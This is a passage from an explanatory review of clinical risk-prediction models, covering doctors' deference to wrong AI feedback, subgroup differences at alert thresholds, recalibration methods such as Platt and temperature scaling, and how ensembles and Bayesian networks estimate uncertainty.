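Dusunceli Atman and colleagues did not test readers without AI, so some of the gap may reflect help from the correct advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* avoids this problem by comparing people's readings of X-ray examinations before and after they saw the AI's output. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, a much smaller effect than in the breast imaging experiments. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points overall and 13.0 among students. If every mistake matters equally, readers would therefore benefit on average unless the AI was wrong on more than about 74% of examinations, or 58% for students. This supports Kattan's view that a model only has to beat the alternative, although wrong feedback can still harm a patient whose doctor was right before seeing it.

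Clinicians may rely more on risk scores than on these image-reading aids. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. A radiologist can look at the mammogram again, but nobody at the bedside can check whether a 12% risk of death should have been 20%.

The two breast imaging experiments compared correct advice with wrong advice but didn't separately vary how confident the wrong advice looked, so they can't show whether doctors are more likely to follow wrong advice when it comes with a score of 95% rather than 65%. Similarly, *Augmentation or erosion?* says that the confident language of generative models plausibly makes automation bias worse, but that this hasn't been directly tested.

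### Who bears the hidden errors

An alert threshold that suits most patients can work badly for some groups. At the threshold that Tuttle and colleagues used, Epic's second version caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69 but only 35% among those under 34. The 35% is a rough figure because the younger group had only 54 cases. The AUC, however, was higher in the younger group (0.87 against 0.75). Wong and colleagues compared the model's AUC across groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major disparities beyond those linked to how common sepsis was. But comparing AUCs can't detect differences in the share of cases caught at a given threshold, like the one at Tufts.

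Riley and colleagues point out that a model's risk estimates are less certain for patients with characteristics that were rare in the training data, and that these patients could be harmed if the model fails to flag them for treatment. They cite a chemotherapy model that was more uncertain about Black patients, though the example doesn't include measured harm.

Suppose developers have records from 9,500 patients in one group and 500 in another, and they estimate each group's risk by counting outcomes. If 18% of both groups have the outcome, the 95% interval is about 17.2% to 18.8% for the larger group and 14.6% to 21.4% for the smaller. At a treatment threshold of 20%, the decision is clear for the larger group and uncertain for the smaller, but a doctor who sees only "18%" can't tell the two cases apart. A real model usually shares information between groups, which narrows the second interval.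 But if the predictors work differently in the smaller group, the narrower interval may be centered on the wrong risk.

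## How much does recalibrating the number fix?

Recalibration corrects a model's predicted risks without retraining the model. Analysts take patients who were not in the training data, compare their predicted risks with their outcomes, and fit a short formula that converts each predicted risk into a corrected one. The computing takes seconds, so this is the quickest remedy for risks that are too extreme, too high or too low.

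### Three corrections

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with the model's score z as its only predictor:

q = σ(a + b × z)

Here σ is the sigmoid function and q is the corrected risk. The intercept a moves everyone's risk up or down, and the slope b spreads the risks out or pulls them together. Medical statisticians call the same procedure logistic recalibration. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) uses it with the usual interpretation, in which b is the calibration slope and a model with a = 0 and b = 1 needs no correction.

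Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for neural networks, has no intercept. It divides every score by a single number, the temperature T:

q = σ(z / T)

Dividing the scores by a temperature T above 1 makes the risks less extreme. With several classes, the same T divides every score, so the most likely class and the accuracy don't change. Analysts choose T, like a and b, to minimize log loss on the held-out patients.

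Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises, without assuming a formula for the correction. It sets the height of each step to minimize the squared difference between corrected risks and outcomes. Unlike temperature scaling, it can correct a model that is right at low risks and wrong at high ones. But it needs more data, because the height of each step depends only on the patients whose scores fall within it.

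All three corrections need patients from outside the training set, because a network that fits its training outcomes almost perfectly has little error there to correct. Analysts then need another group of patients to test the corrected scores. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which forecasts antibiotic resistance, chose the correction with the lowest ECE on its test patients and then reported that same ECE. The paper acknowledges that this makes the figure optimistic.

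### Rare outcomes need an intercept

A score of 3 gives a risk of 0.953. Dividing the score by a temperature of 1.8 reduces it to 1.67, which lowers the risk to 0.841. In *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) fitted temperatures from 1.07 to 2.14 for eight image classifiers, so 1.8 is a realistic value.

The same temperature moves a score of −3 to −1.67, which raises the risk from 0.047 to 0.159. Suppose the outcome is death, about 5% of patients die, and most of them have scores near −3. For every 1,000 patients with that score, the original model predicted 47 deaths, which was about right, and the rescaled model predicts 159. This happens because temperature scaling pulls every risk towards 0.5, when these risks should move towards the overall death rate of about 0.05.

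Platt scaling can do that. With a slope of 1/1.8 and an intercept of −1.33, a score of −3 stays at 0.047, a score of 0 falls from 0.5 to 0.21, and a score of −5 rises from 0.007 to 0.016. (An analyst who fitted only a temperature to these patients would not end up with 1.8, because predicting so many extra deaths would raise the log loss. The fitted value would be a compromise nearer 1, and much of the overconfidence would remain.)

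Even a small change of temperature can matter. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) simulated patients with known true risks to test three large networks that predict from a hospital's table of data without further training. The developers of one of them, TabICLv2, set its temperature at 0.9. When 3% of patients had the outcome and the network had 3,000 patients to learn from, its average predicted risk was about a fifth too low. When Ebrahim raised the temperature to 1.0 in simulations with a 10% outcome rate and 3,000 patients, the share of samples with roughly correct calibration rose from 8–13% to 62–71%.

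Sometimes miscalibration comes almost entirely from the intercept. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes a model for patients having an aortic repair. At a second hospital, its calibration slope was 0.859, not clearly different from 1, but its intercept was 1.633. With a slope of 1, that intercept would raise a predicted risk of 10% to about 36%. Temperature scaling could not have made this correction for every patient, because dividing the logit by T never moves a risk across 50%.

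### Results on photographs, text and tumours

In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared several corrections on image and text classifiers. The table gives the ECE for five of them. Matrix scaling extends Platt scaling to many classes, with a separate weight for every pair of classes.

| Data and network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Isotonic | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, 110 layers | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.050 | 0.255 |
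| CIFAR-100 photographs, 5 layers | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.132 |
| ImageNet photographs, 161 layers | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.052 | not available |
| 20 News articles | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.091 |
| Reuters articles | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.016 |

In tests by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling, which fits a single number, corrected most of the miscalibration, while matrix scaling often made it worse. With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 numbers to fit, and they had 5,000 held-out images to fit them on. Temperature scaling did not improve the Reuters network, which was already well calibrated.

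We can infer little about rare medical outcomes from these results. The CIFAR-100 classes are all equally common, so pulling every prediction towards equal probabilities does no harm there. Guo and colleagues also assumed that the held-out and future cases come from the same source.

In *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities*, Ghawami (2026) tried Platt scaling on three deep networks that predict breast cancer survival from microscope slides and gene activity, dividing the patients into five parts and running a calibration test on each. Before correction, two of the networks failed the test on all five parts and the third failed on four. After Platt scaling, the number of failed parts fell to one, two and three, and the networks ranked patients exactly as before. Isotonic regression, fitted on about 360 data points, left all three networks failing on four parts. Each part contained only about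 30 events, so a network could pass the test and still be noticeably miscalibrated.

### When people disagree about the right answer

All these corrections treat the recorded outcome as the truth. That is reasonable for death, but many diagnostic labels are opinions. If 60 of 100 radiologists would call a scan malignant, the majority label is "malignant". An analyst who fits a temperature to such labels will count a prediction of 0.95 as a success, though 0.6 describes the radiologists' views better.

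*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured this effect with ordinary annotators, not doctors. About 51 people had labelled each photograph, and 100 people had judged how the two sentences in each pair were related. Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the full spread of answers, then compared them using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the target.

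A temperature fitted to single labels did worse than one fitted to the spread of opinion in all nine combinations of model and data. The gap was only 0.002 to 0.003 for photographs, but 0.045 to 0.134 for sentences. The temperature that matched the spread of opinion was 1.26 to 3.48 times as high as the one fitted to single labels. Isotonic regression left similar gaps.

The largest gaps are the least reliable, because they come from models that were right only about half the time. Dogah also fitted the two temperatures on different examples, which may explain part of the difference. The remedy for a clinic would be to have several doctors label each case used for recalibration, but Dogah points out that this is impractical in many clinical settings in sub-Saharan Africa.

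### Building calibration into training

Developers can also change the training, as they do with label smoothing. In CURA, the method for predicting risk from hospital notes, Wang and colleagues first train a medical language model on discharge notes and then freeze it, so that it turns each note into a fixed list of numbers. They train 32 small networks on those numbers and average the predicted risks.

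The second stage adds two penalties to the log loss. One compares the model's uncertainty, which is 0 for a risk of 0 or 1 and highest at 0.5, with the probability that it gave to the wrong outcome. A confident mistake costs a lot, and a confident correct prediction costs little. The other penalty looks up the 100 or 200 patients with the most similar notes and finds the share s who had the outcome. It has the same effect as replacing the patient's recorded outcome y (0 or 1) with a softer target:

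t = (y + w × s) / (1 + w)

The weight w is largest when the similar patients had mixed outcomes. At the published settings it never exceeds 0.01, so the target moves by less than 1 percentage point. For death within seven days, the first penalty, which applies to confident mistakes, cut the log loss from 0.120 to 0.077 on its own. The second penalty alone cut it only to 0.118.

Wang and colleagues tested CURA on MIMIC-IV, using about 323,000 hospital stays for the two outcomes after discharge and 142,000 for the other three. The table shows Brier scores for BioGPT, one of the three language models. The last column, calculated from the outcome rates, shows the score from giving every patient the average risk.

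| Outcome | Rate | Standard training | CURA | Average risk for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Intensive care for over a day | 2.50% | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

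CURA improved every score, but assigning every patient the same risk would have scored better on all five outcomes. The model ranked patients well for death within seven days (AUC 0.892), so the extra weight on rare outcomes in training had probably left its risks too high. Platt scaling, which fits only two parameters, might have removed much of that error, but Wang and colleagues did not compare CURA with it or with temperature scaling.

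They also report that CURA gave the least false reassurance on four of the five outcomes. They count a patient as falsely reassured if the outcome occurred even though the predicted risk and the uncertainty were both below 0.1. On their uncertainty scale, meeting both conditions requires a predicted risk below about 1.3%. A model that overestimates everyone's risk will do well on this measure, so a good result doesn't show that the predicted risks are accurate.

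### Local recalibration, and how many patients it takes

Hospitals differ enough that one correction rarely works for all of them. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (Johnson, Pollard and Naumann, 2018) applied one logistic regression to hospitals whose data it had not been trained on. Actual deaths ranged across the hospitals from 0.56 to 1.43 times the number predicted.

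The cheapest local fix changes only the intercept. The web version of *ARMD-Predict* lets a hospital enter its own rate of antibiotic resistance, and then shifts each prediction:

logit(new risk) = logit(old risk) − logit(training rate) + logit(local rate)

A hospital can adjust a stated risk to its local rate of resistant infections by taking the risk's score z (its logit), adding the logit of the local rate and subtracting the logit of the training rate. If the rate was 20% in training and is 10% locally, a stated risk of 30% becomes 16%. The hospital needs only a reliable local rate, but the formula assumes label shift, in which resistant infections look the same everywhere and differ only in how common they are.

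A hospital with outcomes for its own patients can estimate the shift directly. *Minding non-collapsibility of odds ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models* (2021) recalls a model of pain after surgery that predicted an average risk of 57.7% in a new group of patients, of whom 36.1% had the outcome. Multiplying everyone's odds by about 0.41 roughly closes that gap. (The exact correction is somewhat larger, because the sigmoid is curved.)

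Platt scaling needs more patients than adjusting the intercept alone because it also estimates the slope. In Ebrahim's tests on real data, 55% of the new patients died or were dependent after a stroke, compared with 80% of the training patients. Recalibrating on 500 local patients cut the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.20–0.22 to 0.014–0.023. Recalibrating on 100 patients often made the predictions worse, and in one simulation it raised a network's average error from 0.015 to 0.035. Even with 500 patients, recalibration made predictions slightly worse when the model had been trained on 3,000 patients from the same population. Isotonic regression was the worst method with either 100 or 500 patients.

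*Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) studied a readmission score at three hospitals in Tennessee. Under the formal guideline it used, each hospital needed about 14,000 to 16,500 patients for recalibration. The city hospital had about 42,000, but the two rural ones had 3,187 and 905. Recalibrating with so few patients brought the score closer to good calibration at the rural hospitals on average, but its calibration varied more from year to year. Pooling patients from all three hospitals hardly helped, because the city hospital supplied 88% to 97% of them.

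The guideline figure is probably so high because the score ranks patients poorly, with an AUC of 0.56 to 0.68. Its predicted risks then vary little between patients, which makes the slope hard to estimate. Checking a better model takes fewer patients. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* gives 949 patients, 408 of them with the outcome, for checking the slope of a Covid-19 model with an AUC of 0.77. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. If 5% of patients have the outcome, finding 200 of them takes a sample of 4,000. Ebrahim's 500 is therefore best read as the point where recalibrating a clearly wrong model starts to help, but it is too few to confirm that the recalibrated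 risks are right.

A small hospital is still better off recalibrating a shared model than building its own. At the largest hospital Johnson and colleagues tested, the shared model had an AUC of 0.849, which recalibration leaves unchanged. A model built from local patients alone started at 0.614 and reached only 0.796 after 2,400 patients.

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue in *Against reflexive recalibration* that hospitals should find out why a model is wrong before correcting it. In one of their examples, a hospital recalibrates a cancer model because its pathologists grade tumours differently from those where the model was built. If the hospital is about to adopt the grading system used where the model was built, the original model will soon be the right one. Similarly, if missing laboratory results cause a model to drift, a correction fitted while they are missing will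 be wrong once they return. Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration after a hospital has looked for the cause, which they admit can be hard to find. A hospital can at least look for missing inputs and changed definitions before recalibrating, then check calibration again after any change in patients or practice.

### What recalibration leaves uncorrected

A single recalibration formula cannot remove differences in calibration between groups. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (Liou, Scott and colleagues, 2024) examined a random forest in use at five New York hospitals. The model overestimated risk for both sexes, but the calibration intercept was −1.49 for women and −0.88 for men. With one shared correction halfway between the two, a stated risk of 20% would have meant about 16% for a woman and 25% for a man. After recalibration,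 the intercepts were −0.11 for women and 0 for men. A shared formula could hardly have narrowed the gap that much, so the researchers seem to have recalibrated the model separately for each sex.

After recalibration, the model flagged 35% of malnourished patients, down from 75%, because the predicted risks fell while the threshold apparently stayed the same. Flagging fewer patients would be correct if the hospitals had chosen that threshold by weighing benefit against harm, but if they had chosen it to catch most cases, they would need to lower it.

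Multicalibration extends the correction to many overlapping groups. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* describes a version that adjusts predictions until the average error is at most 0.01 in every combination of group and risk band. It skips combinations with less than 0.1% of the patients to avoid fitting noise. Developers can also impose the requirement during training, as in *In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization* (2025), whose models were often better calibrated than four alternatives in most subgroups. Both approaches need enough patients in each group, and a rural hospital with 905 patients in total doesn't have them.

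Recalibration also can't show how unstable a patient's risk is, because it gives every patient with the same score the same new risk. Suppose a network gives a patient a score of −3 and a retrained copy gives −1, which correspond to risks of 0.047 and 0.27. Applying the Platt correction from the earlier example to both leaves the first risk at 0.047 and lowers the second to 0.13. The risks are now closer, but with a treatment threshold of 10% they still lead to opposite decisions, and a doctor who sees only the first risk can't tell that retraining the network would change the decision.

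## How do ensembles and Bayesian networks measure a model's doubt?

Ensembles and Bayesian networks estimate how much a patient's predicted risk would change if the model were retrained. They use many plausible sets of weights instead of one, and each set produces a risk for the patient. The average of these risks is the prediction, and their spread estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

### Averaging over plausible weights

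In Bayesian statistics, the analyst starts with a prior, p(w), which describes how plausible each set of weights w is before any data arrive. The usual choice is a bell curve around zero for every weight. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training outcomes D. After rescaling, the result is the posterior, p(w | D), which is high for weights that fit the training data and are plausible under the prior. The probability of outcome y for a patient with record x is then

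p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The integral averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by each network's posterior probability. As the training data grow, the posterior concentrates on networks that make the same predictions, so the spread of the predictions shrinks.

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights. Developers instead approximate it by averaging the predictions from a limited number, M, of weight sets. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves through the possible weights and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It comes closest to the exact answer but is too slow for most networks. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reviews the faster methods and notes that their results often differ substantially from those of Markov chain Monte Carlo.

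### Deep ensembles

To build a deep ensemble, developers train the same design M times from different random starts and keep all the networks. They often use five, because each additional network adds less. Unlike in bootstrapping, every network trains on the same patients, so the spread of their predictions leaves out the uncertainty that comes from which patients were sampled. Miller and Blume found that the sample matters much more than the random start when there are few patients, so an ensemble trained on a small dataset can look much too certain.

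Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the success of ensembles to the shape of the log loss, which has many separate valleys. Networks that start training with different weights end in different valleys. These networks fit the training patients about equally well but can disagree about new ones. Most methods that need less computation explore a single valley and so tend to underestimate the uncertainty.

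Averaging also improves the predictions. Suppose that 40% of a group of patients have the outcome, and that one network predicts a risk of 0.1 for all of them and another predicts 0.7. The two networks have log losses of 0.98 and 0.87, while their average prediction of 0.4 has a log loss of 0.67. The log loss of the averaged risk is never higher than the average of the networks' log losses, but the gain is small if the networks mostly agree. Dusenberry and colleagues combined all 200 of their networks, which lowered the log loss on the MIMIC-III test patients from 0.209 to 0.205 and raised the AUC from 0.862 to 0.864.

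An ensemble's average prediction is less extreme than that of its most extreme network, which helps if the networks are overconfident. If each network is already well calibrated, the average can be underconfident. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but cite evidence that their advantage narrows once developers calibrate the individual networks. The main drawback is that five networks take five times the training, storage and computing of one.

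### Cheaper approximations

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units in a network at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. Developers normally turn it off for predictions. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same patient through the network many times, and treat the results as an ensemble. It was the most common method in the healthcare studies that Loftus and colleagues reviewed in 2022, probably because it takes one training run and hardly any new code. But the networks in this ensemble share their weights and stay near a single solution found in training. The spread of their results also depends on the dropout rate, which developers may have chosen for accuracy, so a wide spread may partly reflect that setting.

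Variational inference gives each weight its own bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation that the network learns. Training minimizes

average log loss over the bell curves + KL(bell curves ‖ prior)

Here the log loss is summed over all training patients, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Training narrows the curve for a weight that matters for fitting the data, because moving that weight would raise the first term, but leaves the curve wide and close to the prior if the data barely constrain the weight. To make a prediction, the program repeatedly draws a full set of weights from the curves and calculates the risk. The method doubles the number of parameters. Its usual form treats all weights as independent and covers a single valley, and in benchmarks the method has generally done worse than deep ensembles.

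The Laplace approximation starts from a network that developers have already trained. It measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their final values, and fits a bell curve that is narrow where the loss is steep and wide where it is flat. Most developers apply it only to the last layer. A patient's score z then has a standard deviation s, and the average risk is roughly

σ(z / √(1 + πs²/8))

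where σ is the sigmoid. A score of 3 normally means a risk of 95%. With s = 0.5 the average risk is still about 95%, but with s = 2 it falls to 87%. Unlike the fixed divisor in temperature scaling, this one is larger for patients whose score is less certain. The weakness is that a last-layer method treats all the earlier layers as if they were known exactly.

The table compares each method's computing requirements with those of one ordinary network. It includes evidential learning, a fifth method that needs only one network and one pass.

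| Method | What varies | Training | Each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | All weights, in M separate networks | M times | M passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are switched off | Same | One pass per sample |
| Variational inference | Every weight, around a learned mean | About twice | One pass per sample |
| Last-layer Laplace | Weights of the last layer | Same, plus measuring the loss curve | One pass |
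| Evidential learning | Nothing: the network outputs a distribution | Same | One pass |

In some ensembles, the members share most of their weights to reduce computing costs. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the members of one such design, BatchEnsemble, were nearly identical, so the ensemble behaved much like a single network.

### Splitting the uncertainty with entropy

Once there are several predictions for a patient, the standard way to summarize them is entropy. For a yes-or-no outcome with risk p, it is

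H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 bits when the risk is 0 or 1 and peaks at 1 bit when the risk is 0.5. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' average risk. The aleatoric part is the average of the networks' separate entropies, and the epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part. The table shows this calculation for two pairs of networks.

| | Networks at 0.1 and 0.7 | Networks at 0.4 and 0.4 |
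|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.971 bits | 0.971 bits |
| Aleatoric part | 0.675 bits | 0.971 bits |
| Epistemic part | 0.296 bits | 0 bits |

For the first pair, the separate entropies are 0.469 and 0.881 bits, which average 0.675. The entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.971 bits. The difference of 0.296 bits is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of network, which is how much learning which network was right would reduce uncertainty about the outcome, on average. If both networks predict 0.4, learning which was right would not reduce that uncertainty.

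The split can distinguish between patients like Anna and Beth, the invented patients who both had a mean risk of 0.06. Both have a total uncertainty of 0.327 bits, but the epistemic part is zero for Anna and 0.098 bits for Beth. The epistemic part is 0.010 bits for the third patient, whose risk was either 0.045 or 0.12. Ranking the three by epistemic uncertainty also ranks them by how much they would benefit from learning their true risk.

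The order won't always match, because entropy takes no account of the treatment threshold. Two networks that predict risks of 0.3 and 0.9 have the same epistemic part, 0.296 bits, as two that predict 0.1 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.2, the first two would both lead to treatment, while the other two would lead to opposite decisions.

### One Bayesian network against 200 ordinary ones

Dusenberry and colleagues compared their 200 networks with five Bayesian versions of the same design, trained by variational inference. The versions differed in which weights were drawn from bell curves and which were fixed. One varied only the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each drug, test or word in a patient's record. They drew 200 sets of weights from each version and averaged the predictions. They predicted death in hospital for patients in MIMIC-III and in eICU, a database of more than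 200,000 intensive-care admissions across the United States.

| Weights that vary | MIMIC-III AUC | MIMIC-III log loss | eICU AUC | eICU log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ordinary networks | 0.864 | 0.205 | 0.787 | 0.244 |
| Embeddings | 0.861 | 0.206 | 0.773 | 0.162 |
| Output layer | 0.857 | 0.225 | 0.758 | 0.181 |
| Hidden and output layers | 0.861 | 0.210 | 0.782 | 0.171 |
| Recurrent, hidden and output layers | 0.854 | 0.215 | 0.781 | 0.158 |
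| All weights | 0.855 | 0.210 | 0.782 | 0.154 |

On MIMIC-III, the version with Bayesian embeddings almost equalled the ensemble. The version that varied only the output layer had the highest log loss of the five on both databases. That is a reason for caution about last-layer methods, although it did not use the Laplace approximation. The ensemble's log loss of 0.244 on eICU looks odd, because it was 0.144 on the validation patients, with almost the same AUC, and no Bayesian version's loss rose by more than 0.02 between the two groups. The 0.244 may be a misprint, so it is weak evidence that Bayesian networks beat ensembles.

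The network with Bayesian embeddings has far fewer parameters than an ensemble, but the difference depends on the ensemble's size. The Bayesian network has 7.22 million parameters, while 200 ordinary networks with 6.16 million each have about 1.23 billion. A more typical ensemble of five would have 31 million, roughly four times as many as the Bayesian network. The Bayesian network's advantage is smaller at the bedside than in training and storage, because the program still has to run it once for every set of weights it draws.

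It is less clear whether a Bayesian network measures the same uncertainty as an ensemble. Dusenberry and colleagues plotted the spread of each method's predictions for four patients and judged the spreads similar by eye. A hospital that wanted to replace an ensemble with a Bayesian network would need that comparison for many more patients, especially those near a decision threshold.

Bayesian embeddings can also show where the uncertainty comes from. Common words in the clinical notes, such as "the" and "with", had the least uncertain embeddings. Rare words such as "labwork", which appeared 272 times in the training data, had some of the most uncertain.

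Across the ensemble's 200 seeds, networks that did better for men tended to do worse for women, with a correlation of −0.44. A developer who keeps only one network is therefore unknowingly choosing which patients it works slightly better for.

### Training a network to be uncertain

Ordinary variational inference does not give a network examples of patients whose predictions should be uncertain. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, 2026) adds such examples in a method called MedCertAIn, which predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive-care records and a chest X-ray. The dataset has 6,215 stays with both types of data, including 4,485 for training and 1,242 for testing.

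The researchers built a second set of 5,347 examples. Most were training patients whose data they had deliberately corrupted, for instance by adding noise to the vital signs, reversing their time order, or blurring the X-ray. The other 862 were real patients whose X-ray and records seemed mismatched, based on a separate network trained to pair them. MedCertAIn's training loss combines the two terms of variational inference with a third that penalizes confident predictions on this second set.

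They judged the result mainly by selective AUC. To calculate it, they ranked the test patients by the entropy of their average risk, removed the most uncertain ones in steps from 0% to 99%, and averaged the AUCs for the remaining patients across all steps.

| Method | AUC | Selective AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.819 | 0.659 | 0.032 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.820 | 0.657 | 0.035 |
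| Deep ensemble | 0.819 | 0.657 | 0.035 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.822 | 0.681 | 0.036 |
| Ordinary variational inference | 0.820 | 0.711 | 0.046 |
| MedCertAIn | 0.835 | 0.857 | 0.043 |

For every method except MedCertAIn, removing the "uncertain" patients made the ranking worse. Most patients survive, so few have a predicted risk above 0.5, and those with the highest entropy are mostly those at the highest risk. Once these patients are removed, the rest all have low risks that are hard to tell apart. MedCertAIn probably avoided this by assigning a risk close to 1 to more of the patients who died, which kept them in the group.

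Most of MedCertAIn's improvement came from the corrupted data. Its selective AUC was 0.841 with only those examples and 0.749 with only the mismatched patients. Using only X-rays, MedCertAIn was no better than an ordinary network (0.567 against 0.569).

Lechuga López and colleagues also predicted death over three months, six months and a year. MedCertAIn again had the best selective AUC, between 0.66 and 0.68, but its ECE was higher than the ordinary network's in all four tasks. The deep ensemble's ECE was lower than the ordinary network's at three and six months but higher in the other two tasks, so averaging did not reliably correct miscalibration here. All the data came from one Boston hospital.

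### Does the uncertainty add anything to the risk?

For a yes-or-no outcome, the entropy of the average risk depends only on that risk, so a doctor who already knows the risk learns nothing from the entropy. A patient with a 40% risk always has an entropy of 0.971 bits, whether the risk comes from one network or 200. MedCertAIn uses this measure, and so does *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (2026), which calculates the entropy from the network's predicted probability. MedCertAIn's gain therefore comes from predicting different risks, since its entropy adds no information about how certain those risks are.

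Another result in the same study supports this reading. DrFuse, a network with a different design and no Bayesian component, reached a selective AUC of 0.785 for predicting death in hospital. This was higher than those of the ensemble, dropout and ordinary variational inference, even though DrFuse was the worst calibrated of them all, with an ECE of 0.089.

Sampling does not always improve on simple recalibration. *MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025) combined Monte Carlo dropout with a calibration step in language models that answer medical exam questions. The combination cut the ECE by 0.23 to 0.33, but temperature scaling alone did as well with less computation. Deep ensembles were better at ranking answers by their chance of being wrong, and the combination did not help models that were already well calibrated.

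Disagreement between networks, unlike the entropy of their average, adds information beyond the average risk. In the 200-network experiment, patients with the same average risk had different spreads. However, the average risk limits how large the spread can be. The standard deviation across networks can't exceed 14 percentage points at an average risk of 2%, but it can reach 50 at an average risk of 50%. Spread and risk therefore tend to rise together. Dusenberry and colleagues found that both increased with age, so a wider spread in older patients doesn't by itself show that the model has learned less about them.

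Disagreement between networks is more useful for some tasks than for others. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) compared the probability of the most likely class with mutual information, a measure of disagreement, on photographs. The probability was better at picking out wrong answers on familiar kinds of images, because many of those errors come from images that are ambiguous to every network. Mutual information was better at picking out images from an unfamiliar collection. If the same holds in medicine, the predicted risk is the better guide to which patients a model will misclassify among those similar to its training data, and disagreement is more useful for finding patients for whom the model lacks data.

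A better set of predictions can also make the total entropy more useful. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) ranked classifications by entropy and measured how well this separated wrong answers from right ones. Its proposed method had an average AUC of 0.923 across six language models, compared with 0.760 for the models' raw outputs. The most accurate of the four other methods scored only 0.584, so a model can be accurate even when its entropy barely separates wrong answers from right ones. This test suits diagnosis better than prognosis because it needs answers that are clearly right or wrong, and a predicted 40% risk of death isn't wrong just because the patient survives.

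### Can anyone separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

A second objection is that the aleatoric and epistemic parts don't measure two different things. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, concludes that nobody can split them exactly. It cites experiments in which the two parts were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images, which the epistemic part should do better, and at predicting disagreement among human labellers, which the aleatoric part should do better.

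*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark in which the rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. A high correlation could be genuine, since an unusual patient may be both hard to predict and poorly represented in the data. But in another comparison, the correlation was 0.312 for a network trained from scratch and 0.985 for one pretrained on other data, which is so high that the second number adds almost nothing to the first.

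Some of the link is purely mathematical. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small ensemble can't produce certain combinations of the two parts. If five networks predict an average risk of 2%, they disagree most, by this measure, when one predicts 10% and the others 0%. Even then, the epistemic part is only 0.048 of the total 0.141 bits, or about a third. With 50 networks, one could predict 100% and the rest 0%, which would make all of the uncertainty epistemic. A five-network ensemble therefore can't show when a low-risk patient's uncertainty is mostly epistemic.

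Large networks make more confident predictions, so they reach this limit more often. When Christensen and colleagues trained image networks with 4 to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of the total uncertainty fell as the networks grew, to about 20% in the largest. Adding networks to the ensemble raised the share. Christensen and colleagues don't regard the limit as the only cause of the fall. A large network may already average over many smaller ones inside it, which would make separately trained copies agree more.

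Mutual information has a further peculiarity: it depends on where the disagreement occurs. Networks at 1% and 21% have an epistemic part of 0.089 bits, and networks at 40% and 60% only 0.029, though the gap is 20 points in both cases. This is one of several flaws that lead *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) to split the variance instead:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

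where p̄ is the average risk. For networks at 0.1 and 0.7, the total of 0.24 divides into an aleatoric 0.15 and an epistemic 0.09. Both of the pairs with a 20-point gap have an epistemic part of 0.01. That is tidier, but a doctor with a 5% treatment threshold has good reason to care more about the gap between 1% and 21%, and neither formula includes the threshold.

Changing the formula also can't help if the networks disagree too little. Dividing every score by the same temperature makes this worse by narrowing the gaps between the networks' scores. *JUCAL* (2026) therefore calibrates the networks' disagreement separately from each network's own uncertainty, so developers can increase the disagreement without making every network less confident.

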